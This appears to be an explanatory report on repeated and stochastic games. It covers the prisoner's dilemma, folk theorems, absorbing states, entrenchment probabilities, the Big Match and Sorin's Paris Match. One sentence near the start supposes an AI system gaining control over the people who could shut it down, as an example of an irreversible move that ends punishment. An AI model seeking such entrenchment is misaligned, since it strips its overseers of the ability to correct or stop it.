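# Repeated games in which a single deviation permanently changes the game

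## How repetition supports cooperation, and what an irreversible move changes

In game theory, a repeated game is one in which the same players face the same choice many times, each seeing what the others did before. Economists and political scientists use repeated games to explain how people, firms and states cooperate when no court or government can make them keep a promise. In these explanations, a player who cheats gains something today, but the others can punish that player in every later round.

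For this to work, tomorrow's game has to be the same as today's, and some moves change the game permanently. A firm can price so low that its only rival goes bankrupt. A state can win a war that leaves its neighbour unable to fight again, and an AI system might gain control over the people who could have shut it down. After such a move, the victim may be unable to retaliate or may no longer exist. Whether cooperation can survive the temptation to make such a move depends mostly on how likely the move is to work and how much the winner then gets. Patience also matters. It supports cooperation in the ordinary repeated game, but once a move can be irreversible, patience may be useless or do harm.

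### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version below, each cell lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two players play the game only once, each gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector). So both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

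Now suppose the game repeats forever. The cooperation payoff, c = 3, is what a player gets in each period while everyone cooperates. The deviation payoff, d = 5, is what a player gets in the one period when it defects and its partner still cooperates. The punishment payoff, v = 1, is what the deviator gets in each later period, once the partner defects as well.

The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period counts as 9 now, and a payoff of 10 the period after that counts as 8.1. A patient player has δ near 1. The discount factor can also represent the chance that the game continues. If there is a 90 per cent chance of another round, a player who cares equally about all rounds should still give the next one a weight of 0.9.

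The simplest strategy for sustaining cooperation is the grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Suppose both players follow it. A player who never deviates gets 3 in every period, a stream worth 3/(1−δ) in total. Game theorists usually multiply such totals by (1−δ), which turns them into an average per period, so this stream is worth 3 again. A player who deviates gets 5 once and 1 forever after. In the average, the first period has weight 1−δ and all the later periods together have weight δ. Cooperation therefore holds when

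c ≥ (1−δ)d + δv.

With the numbers above, the condition is 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which holds when δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.3, deviating is worth 3.8 per period, more than the 3 from cooperating, so cooperation breaks down. At δ = 0.9, deviating is worth only 1.4, so neither player has a reason to do it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold. Its only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2 is for both players to defect in every period, and the grim trigger can sustain cooperation once δ reaches 1/2.

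People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as this arithmetic predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas of a fixed length with ones in which chance decided after each round whether there would be another. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic play, by close to the amount theory predicts.

### The folk theorem

The same reasoning works far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. The general result is the folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists all knew it before anyone had published it. It uses the idea of a minmax payoff, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma above that payoff is 1: the worst the partner can do is defect, and the best response to defection is to defect too. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players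 can sustain, as an equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than the minmax payoff. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone.)

When the folk theorem holds, impatience and temptation are no longer enough to rule out cooperation, but cooperation isn't guaranteed. Patient players can sustain payoffs of 3 each, but they can also sustain lopsided arrangements in which one does much better than the other, and mutual defection forever remains an equilibrium at every δ.

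In the basic proof, everyone follows the agreed arrangement until somebody deviates, and the others then hold the deviator to the minmax payoff forever. Deviating brings a gain for one period but a loss in every later one, so a patient enough player has no reason to deviate.

This argument has a gap because carrying out the punishment may hurt the punishers, and a threat that nobody would want to carry out is not credible. Theorists therefore ask for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those in which somebody has cheated. Fudenberg and Maskin describe several ways to construct one. James Friedman had players fall back on an equilibrium of the one-shot game, which nobody has a reason to leave. Dilip Abreu showed that it is enough to consider one kind of threat, a switch to whichever equilibrium is worst for the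 deviator. In Fudenberg and Maskin's own proof for two players, both sides inflict the minmax punishment on each other for a set number of periods and then return to cooperating. With three or more players, the proof needs an extra condition on the payoffs so that the group can reward those who carried out the punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of punishment is easy to make credible, because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Mutual defection also holds each player to its minmax payoff, so no punishment can be harsher than the grim trigger. But every version of the folk theorem's proof requires the other players to remain after the deviation and still be able to lower the deviator's payoff.

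### States that play can never leave

Theorists describe a game that changes as people play it by adding a state. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, trace the idea to a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley, who was the first to define a general dynamic model of a game. In a stochastic game, the state determines the current payoffs and available moves, and the players' actions, often together with chance, determine the next state. A stochastic game with only one state is an ordinary repeated game.

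An absorbing state is one that play never leaves, whatever the players do. An absorbing game is one in which every state except one is absorbing. Play stays in the non-absorbing state until some combination of actions moves it to an absorbing one.

*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) includes a small example in which two players have exactly opposed interests. Each period, player 1 chooses top or bottom and player 2 chooses left or right.

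- Top and left gives player 1 nothing, and the game continues.
- Top and right, or bottom and left, gives player 1 a payoff of 1 in that period and in every later one.
- Bottom and right gives player 1 nothing forever.

Player 2 can beat bottom only by playing right in the same period, and playing right in any other period loses the game. A patient player 1 can exploit this by playing bottom rarely and unpredictably. In terms of δ, Renault's formula for the average payoff player 1 can secure is 1/(1+√(1−δ)). This is 0.67 at δ = 0.75 and 0.91 at δ = 0.99, and it approaches the full payoff of 1 as δ approaches 1. When one success settles everything, being able to wait helps the player trying for it, which will matter later even though this game has no cooperation to lose.

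Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) point out in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* that when the state can change irreversibly, a single deviation can permanently alter both the feasible payoffs and the lowest payoff to which the others can hold each player. They observe that any one-shot game is also the first period of a stochastic game with two states, one of them absorbing. For example, two players might play the prisoner's dilemma once and then move, whatever they chose, to a state that pays both of them 0 forever. Even if they value the future almost as much as the present (δ = 0.999), both will defect, because their future payoffs don't depend on what they do now.

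Fudenberg and Yamamoto recover a folk theorem by restricting attention to irreducible games, in which no single player can stop play from eventually returning to every state. In one of their examples, competing firms gain know-how when they make a sale and lose it through "organizational forgetting". A firm in that model can get ahead, but it can't make its lead permanent. Renault and Ziliotto (2018), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, note that the assumptions behind such theorems all exclude games with several absorbing states that differ in their equilibrium payoffs. They think those games deserve study too, since people do make irreversible choices, such as investing, using up a natural resource, or choosing when to take an action they can take only once.

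### What an irreversible move can do to the game

"Irreversible" covers at least three different changes, and it is worth keeping them apart because they damage cooperation for different reasons.

A move can leave the other players unable to punish the deviator, even though they are still in the game and the underlying payoffs may be much the same. For example, an official might dismiss every judge able to rule against him. This is entrenchment, which means gaining a position from which others can no longer remove, correct or punish the holder.

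A move can also alter the payoffs, and the change need not favour the player who made it. Suppose two fleets share a fishery and one takes the whole stock. The other could still retaliate, but no fish are left, so the deviator has ruined itself along with its rival. Such a permanent change makes cooperation easier. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if defection were certain to be followed by a payoff of 0 forever, instead of the punishment payoff of 1, players would cooperate from δ = 0.4 upwards instead of 0.5. Irreversibility threatens cooperation only when it leaves the deviator better off than punishment would have.

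Finally, a move can remove a player. *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…*, by Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda, describes a market with two firms in which a firm that bankrupts its rival collects monopoly profits forever. The bankruptcy ends punishment, because the only punisher is gone, and it also changes the payoffs, because the survivor can now serve the rival's customers. In a larger group, removing one player has less effect, because the remaining players may be able to punish on the victim's behalf.

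### The condition for cooperation

A small change to the comparison behind the grim trigger accounts for this. The entrenched payoff, w, is what a deviator gets in each later period if the deviation has put it beyond punishment. The entrenchment probability, p, is the chance that one deviation leads to the absorbing state that favours the deviator.

A player who deviates gets d in the current period. After that, with probability p, it gets w forever, and with probability 1−p the attempt fails and it gets v forever. Its expected payoff in each later period is pw + (1−p)v. The current period has weight 1−δ and the later ones have weight δ, as before, so a player is willing to cooperate when

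c ≥ (1−δ)d + δ[pw + (1−p)v].

When p = 0, this reduces to the ordinary condition. The model has the same components as a standard absorbing game, which *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) defines by a payoff for the current stage, a probability of absorption that depends on the actions, and a payoff for all future stages if absorption occurs.

The condition assumes that v reflects the harshest punishment the others can credibly impose. If they would punish less harshly in practice, v is higher and cooperation is harder to sustain than the formula suggests. The numbers that follow are this report's own illustrations, chosen for easy arithmetic, and are not estimates.

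Keep c = 3, d = 5 and v = 1, and let w = 5, so that an entrenched player enjoys forever what an ordinary defector enjoys for one period. The expected later payoff is then 1 + 4p. For very patient players the single period of deviation hardly counts, and the condition shrinks to 3 ≥ 1 + 4p. In general form, the patient limit requires

p ≤ (c−v)/(w−v),

which here is 1/2. The size of the prize matters a great deal in this expression. With w = 20 the largest tolerable p is about 0.105, and with w = 201 it is 0.01.

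When p = 0.25, a deviator expects 2 per period afterwards. The condition is then 3 ≥ 5 − 3δ, so cooperation needs a δ of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2. The irreversible move makes cooperation harder, but players who are patient enough can still sustain it. The required δ rises as p approaches 1/2, reaching 0.83 at p = 0.4 and 0.98 at p = 0.49. At p = 0.6, a deviator expects 3.4 per period afterwards, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 1.6δ, which requires a δ of at least 1.25. Discount factors can't exceed 1, so no amount of patience is enough to sustain cooperation.

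Even a very patient player may gamble away an endless cooperative relationship, because a higher δ raises the value of both the relationship and the permanent gain from a successful deviation. At δ = 0.95, a stream of 3 per period is worth 60 in total and a stream of 5 is worth 100. At δ = 0.99, the two streams are worth 300 and 500, five times as much. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, deviating brings a single extra gain of 2 however patient the player is, while the loss from being punished forever grows with patience, so enough patience makes deviating unprofitable. When the gain can be permanent, the choice depends on the odds of securing it and on its size.

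When the condition fails, what fails is cooperation on the stated terms. If only one of the players has the option of entrenching itself, and the two can make side payments, the other could offer it a little more than 3.4 per period and keep a little less than 2.6, which still beats mutual defection. That way out closes if both players have the same option, since they would then need about 6.8 between them and mutual cooperation produces only 6. (It also relies on the promise of future payments being believable, which is a problem of its own and a central one in the study of war.)

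### Three claims about patience

People who write about irreversible moves often say that "the shadow of the future" stops working. That can mean that cooperation fails at every discount factor δ, that it fails for all δ close to 1, or that patience itself undermines cooperation. These problems are easy to confuse, but they require different remedies.

When d = 5 and p = 0.6, cooperation fails at every δ. Deviating beats cooperating by 2 − 1.6δ per period, which is 1.2 at δ = 0.5 and about 0.42 at δ = 0.99. Patience doesn't cause the failure, since more of it still shrinks the temptation to deviate, as in the ordinary game. But no amount of patience removes the temptation entirely.

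Patience itself can do harm only if deviating requires a sacrifice at first. Keep p = 0.6, but suppose that an attempt at entrenchment uses up everything a player would have earned in that period, as fighting a war or selling below cost might, so that d = 0. The condition is now 3 ≥ 3.4δ, and cooperation survives only for δ up to about 0.88. More patient players attack because the higher expected payoff later outweighs the earnings they lose at first. In general, patience makes deviation more attractive whenever the expected later payoff, pw + (1−p)v, is larger than d.

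| Payoffs (c = 3, v = 1, w = 5) | Average value of deviating | Where cooperation survives |
|---|---|---|
| d = 5, p = 0 | 5 − 4δ | δ of at least 1/2 |
| d = 5, p = 0.25 | 5 − 3δ | δ of at least 2/3 |
| d = 5, p = 0.6 | 5 − 1.6δ | nowhere |
| d = 0, p = 0.6 | 3.4δ | δ up to about 0.88 |

The claim that cooperation fails for all δ close to 1 is the weakest of the three, and the last two rows both satisfy it. A theorem about "sufficiently patient players" can establish only this claim. It does not rule out cooperation among moderately patient players.

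Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, make the strong claim that patience itself does harm. In their model of conflict over time, the waste from conflict rises with how much the players value the future, how much resources can grow, how much each side has at the start, and how effective conflict is. Most of these factors look like they would raise w or p, as used above, though their model is richer than the condition here and the match is loose.

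If cooperation fails at every δ, making the players more or less patient does not help, and only changing the payoffs or the odds might. If cooperation fails because players are too patient, increasing the immediate loss from an attempt deters moderately patient players but has almost no effect on very patient ones, because one bad period matters little to them.

### When a failed attempt can be repeated

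So far, a deviator has had one chance and faced punishment for the rest of the game if the attempt failed. That assumption is generous, because in the absorbing game of *Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, the same situation arises again at the next stage if absorption doesn't occur, and a player can try again.

Suppose a player can make only one attempt, with a 5 per cent chance of success. The player gets 1 in the period of the attempt, and w = 5 and v = 1 as before. The attempt is then worth 1 + 0.2δ per period, which is never more than 1.2. Cooperating is worth 3, so no player would make the attempt, however patient or impatient.

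Now let the player keep trying until it works, getting 1 in each period of trying. Write T for the average value of this plan. In the current period the player gets 1. After that it has a 5 per cent chance of getting 5 forever and a 95 per cent chance of being back where it started, with a plan worth T. So

T = (1−δ) + δ(0.05 × 5 + 0.95T),

which gives T = (1 − 0.75δ)/(1 − 0.95δ). The plan is worth 2.24 at δ = 0.9, 2.95 at δ = 0.95 and 4.33 at δ = 0.99. It beats cooperating once δ exceeds about 0.952.

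When the chance of success per period, p, is 5 per cent, success takes 20 periods on average, and a patient enough player will accept 20 bad periods for the sake of everything that comes after them. A smaller p lengthens the wait but does not protect cooperation among very patient players. With these payoffs, the plan becomes attractive when the discount factor δ exceeds 1/(1+p), which is about 0.990 for a 1 per cent chance per period and 0.999 for a 0.1 per cent chance. Economists often write δ as 1/(1+r), where r is the interest rate per period, so the plan is worthwhile whenever the interest rate is lower than the chance of success.

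In a variation closer to how a real betrayal might go, the first attempt catches the partner still cooperating and yields a payoff of 5, and every later attempt yields 1. Cooperation then survives only for δ between about 0.56 and 0.94. Players less patient than this defect for the quick gain, and more patient players defect for the distant prize. Extra patience therefore helps cooperation at the lower end of the range but hurts it at the upper end, and cooperation fails for all δ close to 1.

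Harsher punishment between attempts does little to deter players. If each period of trying brought a loss of 10 instead of a gain of 1, the threshold in the simple version would rise from 0.952 to about 0.992, and players more patient than that would still go ahead. Limiting the number of attempts works much better. With a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt, thirteen attempts give a 49 per cent chance of at least one success, just under the limit of 1/2 that very patient players can tolerate with these payoffs. A fourteenth attempt raises the chance to 51 per cent, which is over the limit.

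## The Paris Match, a game with one equilibrium payoff at every discount factor

The condition for cooperation compares one plan for cooperating with one plan for deviating. Players can also use more elaborate strategies, such as rewarding each other for restraint and punishing in stages, and the folk theorem for ordinary repeated games relies on these. Such strategies don't help in the Paris Match, a two-player game from 1986. Both players could do better by cooperating, but at every discount factor δ, every equilibrium gives each player only the payoff they could have secured alone.

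The difficulty comes from one player's power to end play permanently. This power is easiest to understand in the Big Match, an older game that the Paris Match alters slightly.

### The Big Match

*On Equilibria in Repeated Games With Absorbing States* (Vrieze and Thuijsman, 1989) traces the Big Match to a 1957 paper by Gillette. In each period, player 1 chooses to continue or stop, and player 2 simultaneously chooses left or right. The table lists player 1's payoffs. Player 2 gets 1 minus player 1's payoff, so the players' interests are exactly opposed.

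| Player 1's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 1 | 0 |
| **Stop** | 0 forever | 1 forever |

Both entries in the bottom row are absorbing, and player 2 has no way to end the game.

Player 1 is in effect guessing player 2's action. Continuing is correct if player 2 plays left, and stopping is correct if player 2 plays right. But player 1 can stop only once, and the result is permanent, so it has to choose carefully when to stop.

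Player 2 can hold player 1 to an average payoff of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every period. With discounting, player 1 can guarantee at least 1/2 by stopping with probability (1−δ)/(2−δ) in each period. This probability is about 9 per cent at δ = 0.9 and 1 per cent at δ = 0.99.

If the players care only about their long-run average payoff, player 1 cannot guarantee itself more than 0 by stopping with the same probability in every period. If that probability is 1 per cent, for example, player 2 can play left every time, and player 1 will eventually stop against left and get 0 forever. If player 1 never stops, player 2 can play right every time, and player 1 again gets 0. In 1968 Blackwell and Ferguson proved that player 1 can still get as close to 1/2 as it likes, but that it has to respond to what player 2 does.

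In their strategy, player 1 tracks its lead, which is the number of periods in which continuing gave a payoff of 1, minus half the number of periods played. It then stops with probability 1/(M + lead)², where M is a large number fixed in advance. With M = 10, the probability of stopping starts at 1 per cent. After 20 periods, it falls to about 0.4 per cent if player 2 has played left 15 times (a lead of 5), and rises to 4 per cent if player 2 has played left only 5 times (a lead of −5). So if player 2 often plays left, hoping to make stopping fail, player 1 rarely stops and receives 1 in each of those periods. If player 2 often plays right, player 1 becomes more likely to stop, and stopping against right wins forever.

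### Sorin's change to the payoffs

In the Big Match the players have nothing to cooperate about. Sorin (1986), in *Asymptotic Properties of a Non-Zero Sum Stochastic Game*, studies a game that differs from it in one number: if player 1 stops while player 2 plays left, player 2 gets 2 forever instead of 1. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first. (Sorin prints the rows and the columns in the opposite order, which makes no difference to the game.)

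| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Stop** | 0, 2 forever | 1, 0 forever |

While play continues, the players share a total of 1 per period. If player 1 stops when player 2 plays left, the total rises to 2, and player 2 gets all of it. Both could therefore gain from a deal in which player 1 stops at once and player 2 plays left with probability 0.4. The expected payoffs per period would be 0.6 for player 1 and 0.8 for player 2.

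Player 2 has an incentive to break this deal. If player 1 is about to stop, player 2 does best to play left for certain and get 2 forever, which leaves player 1 with 0. In an ordinary repeated game player 1 could retaliate in the next period, but here nothing player 1 does after stopping has any effect. Choosing between left and right with a coin flip that both players see doesn't help, at least not in the obvious way, because player 2 gains by playing left when the coin selects right, and player 1 gains by continuing when it selects left.

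In the prisoner's dilemma, players receive the benefits of cooperation while the game goes on, and an irreversible move ends those benefits. In the Paris Match, the extra payoff is available only after the irreversible move, when it's too late to punish anyone.

### The stationary equilibrium

Both players have to randomise because being predictable would hurt them. In the simplest kind of equilibrium, a stationary one, each player uses the same probabilities in every period until play stops. Let q be the probability that player 2 plays left and s the probability that player 1 stops. Let x and y be the expected average payoffs of players 1 and 2.

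Player 1 is willing to randomise only if stopping and continuing are worth the same to it. Stopping pays 1 forever if player 2 plays right, so it is worth 1 − q. Continuing pays 1 now if player 2 plays left, and the next period then looks just like this one, so it is worth (1−δ)q + δx. Both must equal x:

x = 1 − q and x = (1−δ)q + δx.

The equation on the right simplifies to x = q. Together with x = 1 − q, this gives q = x = 1/2.

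Player 2 must likewise be indifferent between left and right. Left pays 2 forever if player 1 stops and nothing now if player 1 continues. Right pays nothing if player 1 stops and 1 now if player 1 continues. So

y = 2s + (1−s)δy for left, and

y = (1−s)[(1−δ) + δy] for right.

These are equal when 2s = (1−s)(1−δ), which gives s = (1−δ)/(3−δ). Substituting this into either line gives y = 2/3.

The equilibrium payoffs are therefore 1/2 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2, whatever δ is. Only the stopping probability changes, from 20 per cent at δ = 0.5 to about 5 per cent at δ = 0.9 and about 0.5 per cent at δ = 0.99.

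The equilibrium payoff doesn't depend on patience because a more patient player 1 stops less often, and the longer wait exactly offsets the smaller weight on each period. At every δ, the periods before player 1 stops account for two-thirds of the total discounted weight on average. The players together receive 1 per period before the stop and an average of 1.5 per period from the stop onwards. Their combined payoff is therefore about 1.17, compared with 1.4 under the deal above.

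### Why longer memories don't help

Sorin proves that strategies with memory do no better in the Paris Match than a stationary equilibrium, which ignores history. This is surprising because in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who ignore history can never cooperate.

He considers all the equilibria of the discounted game, including those in which players remember everything, and picks the one that is best for player 2, which has payoff Y. In the first period of this equilibrium, player 1 can't stop with certainty, because player 2 would respond with left and player 1 would do better to continue. Player 2 can't play right with certainty, because player 1 would stop, and player 2 would then want to switch to left.

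Suppose instead that player 1 continues for certain. Player 2 must then play left at least some of the time, and it gets nothing today when it does. Playing left can be worth Y overall only if the payoff from tomorrow onwards is above Y. But that payoff is itself an equilibrium payoff, and none is higher than Y. Player 2 can't play left for certain either, since player 1 would respond by continuing for certain.

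So both players randomise in the first period, and left and right are both worth Y to player 2. If play continues, the future is worth at most Y. Hence

Y ≤ 2s + (1−s)δY for left, and

Y ≤ (1−s)[(1−δ) + δY] for right.

The inequality for left requires player 1 to stop often enough, and the inequality for right requires it not to stop too often. A single value of s can satisfy both only if Y is at most 2/3. Player 2 can guarantee itself 2/3 whatever player 1 does, as shown below, so player 2's payoff is exactly 2/3 in every equilibrium.

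The argument for player 1 is shorter. Let X be player 1's best equilibrium payoff. Stopping yields 1 − q, so X = 1 − q. Continuing yields at most (1−δ)q + δX, so X is at most q. Together, these imply that X is at most 1/2.

Strategies with memory usually support cooperation by rewarding players later for behaving well now. Players in the prisoner's dilemma can provide that reward by continuing to cooperate, but in the Paris Match it would have to come from a later equilibrium of the same game, which is subject to the same limit.

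Sorin finds the same expected payoffs, 1/2 and 2/3, when the game lasts a fixed number of periods, n. Player 1 then stops in the first period with probability 1/(2n+1). The result holds even for n = 1, so the players expect the same payoffs from playing once as from playing forever.

### What each player can secure alone

Player 2 can secure 2/3 by playing left with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3. Player 2 then gets 1 with probability 2/3 if player 1 continues and 2 with probability 1/3 if player 1 stops, so the expected payoff is 2/3 either way. Player 1 can secure 1/2 by playing as it would in the Big Match, because its own payoffs are the same in both games.

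These are also the players' minmax payoffs. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin, and player 1 can hold player 2 to 2/3 by stopping with probability (1−δ)/(3−δ). The players already use these strategies in the stationary equilibrium, so neither can threaten the other with a lower payoff.

In equilibrium, player 2 tosses a fair coin and expects 2/3, but would get only 1/2 if player 1 never stopped. Playing left a third of the time would guarantee player 2 the same 2/3, so it is hard to see why a cautious player would follow the equilibrium. Sorin points out this oddity, which Aumann and Maschler had noticed in other games.

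### When waiting costs nothing

The players can cooperate again if they don't discount at all and care only about their long-run average payoff. In that game an equilibrium is necessarily approximate, meaning that neither player can gain more than some tiny amount by changing strategy, provided the game lasts long enough. Sorin shows that the equilibrium payoffs are all the points on the line segment from (1/2, 1) to (2/3, 2/3), which includes the deal that gave the players 0.6 and 0.8.

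To reach it, player 2 plays right with probability 0.6 in every period. Player 1 stops with a very small probability, which it adjusts by keeping score as in the Big Match. If player 2 plays left more often than agreed, hoping to collect 2 forever, player 1 becomes less likely to stop. Until play stops, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets nothing whenever player 2 plays left. If play never stops, player 2 averages at most about 0.6, less than the 0.8 it would have had by playing as agreed. Player 1 can therefore punish cheating before making the irreversible move.

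With discounting, player 1 loses by waiting, because it expects 0.4 per period while it waits but could have 0.6 by stopping. At δ = 0.99, one period of delay lowers its average payoff by only 0.002, but in an exact equilibrium player 1 must not be able to gain anything by deviating. So it would stop at once, player 2 would expect this and play left, and the deal would fail.

The discounted equilibrium payoff, (1/2, 2/3), isn't on or near the undiscounted line. Suppose that in an equilibrium of the undiscounted game, player 1 might never stop. Then, late in such a play, player 1 would almost certainly go on continuing, and the players would share only 1 per period. They can secure 1/2 and 2/3, which add up to more than 1, so at least one of them would do better to deviate. In equilibrium, therefore, player 1 eventually stops with probability 1, and without discounting, only the payoffs after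 that count. In the discounted game, the periods before player 1 stops carry two-thirds of the total weight.

How much this gap matters depends on whether players act on very small gains. Renault and Ziliotto's *Limit equilibrium payoffs in Stochastic Games* requires the strategies in an undiscounted equilibrium to be approximately an equilibrium at every δ close enough to 1. Under that definition, very patient players who ignore tiny gains could come close to 0.6 and 0.8 in the discounted game too. The failure at every δ is proved for players who take every gain, however small.

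### What the folk theorems assume

Several folk theorems cover stochastic games, but each makes an assumption that the Paris Match doesn't satisfy. Prajit Dutta's 1995 theorem, as Renault and Ziliotto summarise it, assumes that the long-run feasible payoffs and the long-run minmax payoffs don't depend on the state in which play starts, but in the Paris Match they do. Dutta also assumes that the feasible payoffs are varied enough to reward and punish each player separately.

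| Starting state | Feasible payoffs | Player 1's minmax payoff | Equilibrium payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play continues | Any average of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2) | 1/2 | (1/2, 2/3) |
| Player 1 has stopped against left | (0, 2) only | 0 | (0, 2) |
| Player 1 has stopped against right | (1, 0) only | 1 | (1, 0) |

Fudenberg and Yamamoto assume that the game is irreducible, which rules out absorbing states. In an irreducible game, the other players can make sure that today's state has little effect on the distant future. Patient players care mostly about the distant future, so a deviator can't gain much by moving the game to a state it prefers. By contrast, a player who reaches an absorbing state keeps the advantage forever.

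Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, use the weaker condition that the set of equilibrium payoffs becomes the same from every starting state as δ approaches 1. Irreducibility is enough to guarantee this, and so is having one state that play can reach from every other state whatever the players do. Games in which players take turns to move can also meet the condition, even though they aren't irreducible. The Paris Match doesn't meet it, because each of its three states has a different equilibrium payoff.

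In one of their examples, two parties compete for office, and the party in office can either levy a fixed tax on what households produce or confiscate all of it. A party that confiscates is more likely to lose office, but neither party can hold office forever or lose it forever. Households produce only if confiscation is rare enough.

When the parties are very patient, the formula allows them positive payoffs only if a party that honours the tax is sufficiently less likely to lose office than one that confiscates. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, its chance of losing office in a given period must be less than 30 per cent of a confiscating party's. A party then collects more over an average spell in office by taxing than by confiscating. The model assumes both chances are above zero. If a party could make itself impossible to remove, play would have an absorbing state and the theorem would no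 longer apply.

All these assumptions are sufficient conditions for patient players to cooperate, so where they fail, cooperation may or may not be possible. The prisoner's dilemma with an entrenchment probability of 25 per cent also violates them, because successful entrenchment leads to an absorbing state. Players can still cooperate in this game if δ is at least 2/3.

### When players meet often but the state changes rarely

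δ might be close to 1 because the players are very patient or because the periods are very short. The distinction matters a great deal when the state can change, although it makes no difference in an ordinary repeated game.

Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, study games with short periods. Firms might, for example, adjust their research spending every day, while breakthroughs come once in several years. As the periods shrink, players' discounting over a year and the chance that the state changes within a year stay the same, but players can respond to each other many more times before the state changes.

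This is enough for a folk theorem that allows several absorbing states. Pęski and Wiseman mention, as an example, a market that the first firm to make a breakthrough captures permanently. The payoffs that players can sustain depend on the current state, even in the limit. In each state, players must be able to generate these payoffs using only sustainable payoffs after the next change of state, and every player must get at least the minmax payoff calculated on the same basis. The theorem holds for almost all games with finitely many states, provided the resulting sets of payoffs aren't too thin and players can tell from public information who has deviated.

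Shorter periods and greater patience have different effects on the plan of trying repeatedly for entrenchment. Suppose again that cooperating yields 3, each period of trying yields 1, and success yields 5 forever. If the chance of success per period stays fixed while δ approaches 1, the plan eventually becomes better than cooperating. If δ approaches 1 because the periods get shorter, the chance of success per period shrinks too, and the value of the plan approaches (1 + 5γ)/(1 + γ), where γ is the rate of success divided by the rate at which players discount time. This limit equals the value of cooperating when γ = 1. At γ = 0.5 the plan is worth about 2.3, so cooperation survives however often the players meet. At γ = 2 it is worth about 3.7, and cooperation fails.

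Pęski and Wiseman's theorem doesn't apply to the Paris Match, because stopping takes effect with certainty in the period when player 1 chooses it, however short the period is. If stopping took effect only after a random delay, player 1 could see how player 2 was playing in the meantime and cancel the stop.

The paper also contains a game with no absorbing state in which cooperation fails completely. At any time one of two players can help the other, and the roles switch at random. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. The roles switch at the same rate as players discount time, so a player who can help now expects to be in that role for slightly more than two-thirds of the discounted future, or about 68 per cent at δ = 0.9. If both players always helped, that player would lose about 0.68 on average by helping and gain about 0.64 from being helped, so neither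 player ever helps, whatever δ is. If the help were worth somewhat more than 2, cooperation would be possible once the periods were short enough. Slow change can thus undermine cooperation much as permanent change does, when repayment comes too late to count for enough.

### Equilibrium payoffs that never settle down

The Paris Match has the same equilibrium payoff at every δ. By contrast, Renault and Ziliotto construct games in which the set of equilibrium payoffs does not converge as δ approaches 1.

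In the Paris Match, the paper's simplest example, player 1 can end the game at once and get 1/2 forever, leaving player 2 with nothing. If player 1 goes on, player 2 can end the game in the next period and get 1/2 forever, leaving player 1 with nothing. If both go on, they reach a final stage with 1 per period to share. They can share it only by coordinating, either on an action that pays player 1 everything and lets play continue or on another that pays player 2 everything forever. If they fail to coordinate, both get −1 forever.

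Neither player will go on to the final stage for less than 1/2, so they have to divide the total exactly equally. They can do that only if player 1 takes everything for N periods and player 2 takes everything after that. Player 1's share is then 1 − δ^N, which is 1/2 only if δ^N = 1/2. Since N has to be a whole number, this works at δ ≈ 0.9330 (N = 10) and at δ ≈ 0.9389 (N = 11), but at no δ in between. At the values that work, player 2's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 0 to 1/2. At all other values, player 1 leaves at once and player 2 gets nothing. Both kinds of δ occur arbitrarily close to 1, so the set of equilibrium payoffs does not converge as the players become more patient.

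A slight change in the payoffs destroys this example. Renault and Ziliotto have another that survives small changes, an absorbing game in which only one pair of actions lets play continue. Neither example works if the players share a source of randomness. In the simple game, players who could watch a fair coin in the final stage could let it decide who takes everything, and each would expect 1/2 at every δ. Renault and Ziliotto also prove that if players use only stationary strategies, the set of equilibrium payoffs always converges as players become more patient.

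Shared randomness doesn't solve the problem when the players can't observe the state directly. In the hidden-state version of their work, Renault and Ziliotto give a game in which each player's equilibrium payoff lies between 0.25 and 0.35 at some values of δ, and between 0.65 and 0.75 at others. Both kinds of δ again occur arbitrarily close to 1. The gap between the two ranges persists even if the players can use shared coin flips or communicate, or if the payoffs change slightly. A folk theorem for stochastic games therefore needs an assumption that rules out games like these.

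### Whether an equilibrium exists at all

A stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary equilibrium at every δ below 1. Without discounting, nobody knows whether an equilibrium always exists. The question matters because the strategies in an undiscounted equilibrium also form an approximate equilibrium whenever the players are patient enough, so players can use them without knowing exactly how patient anyone is.

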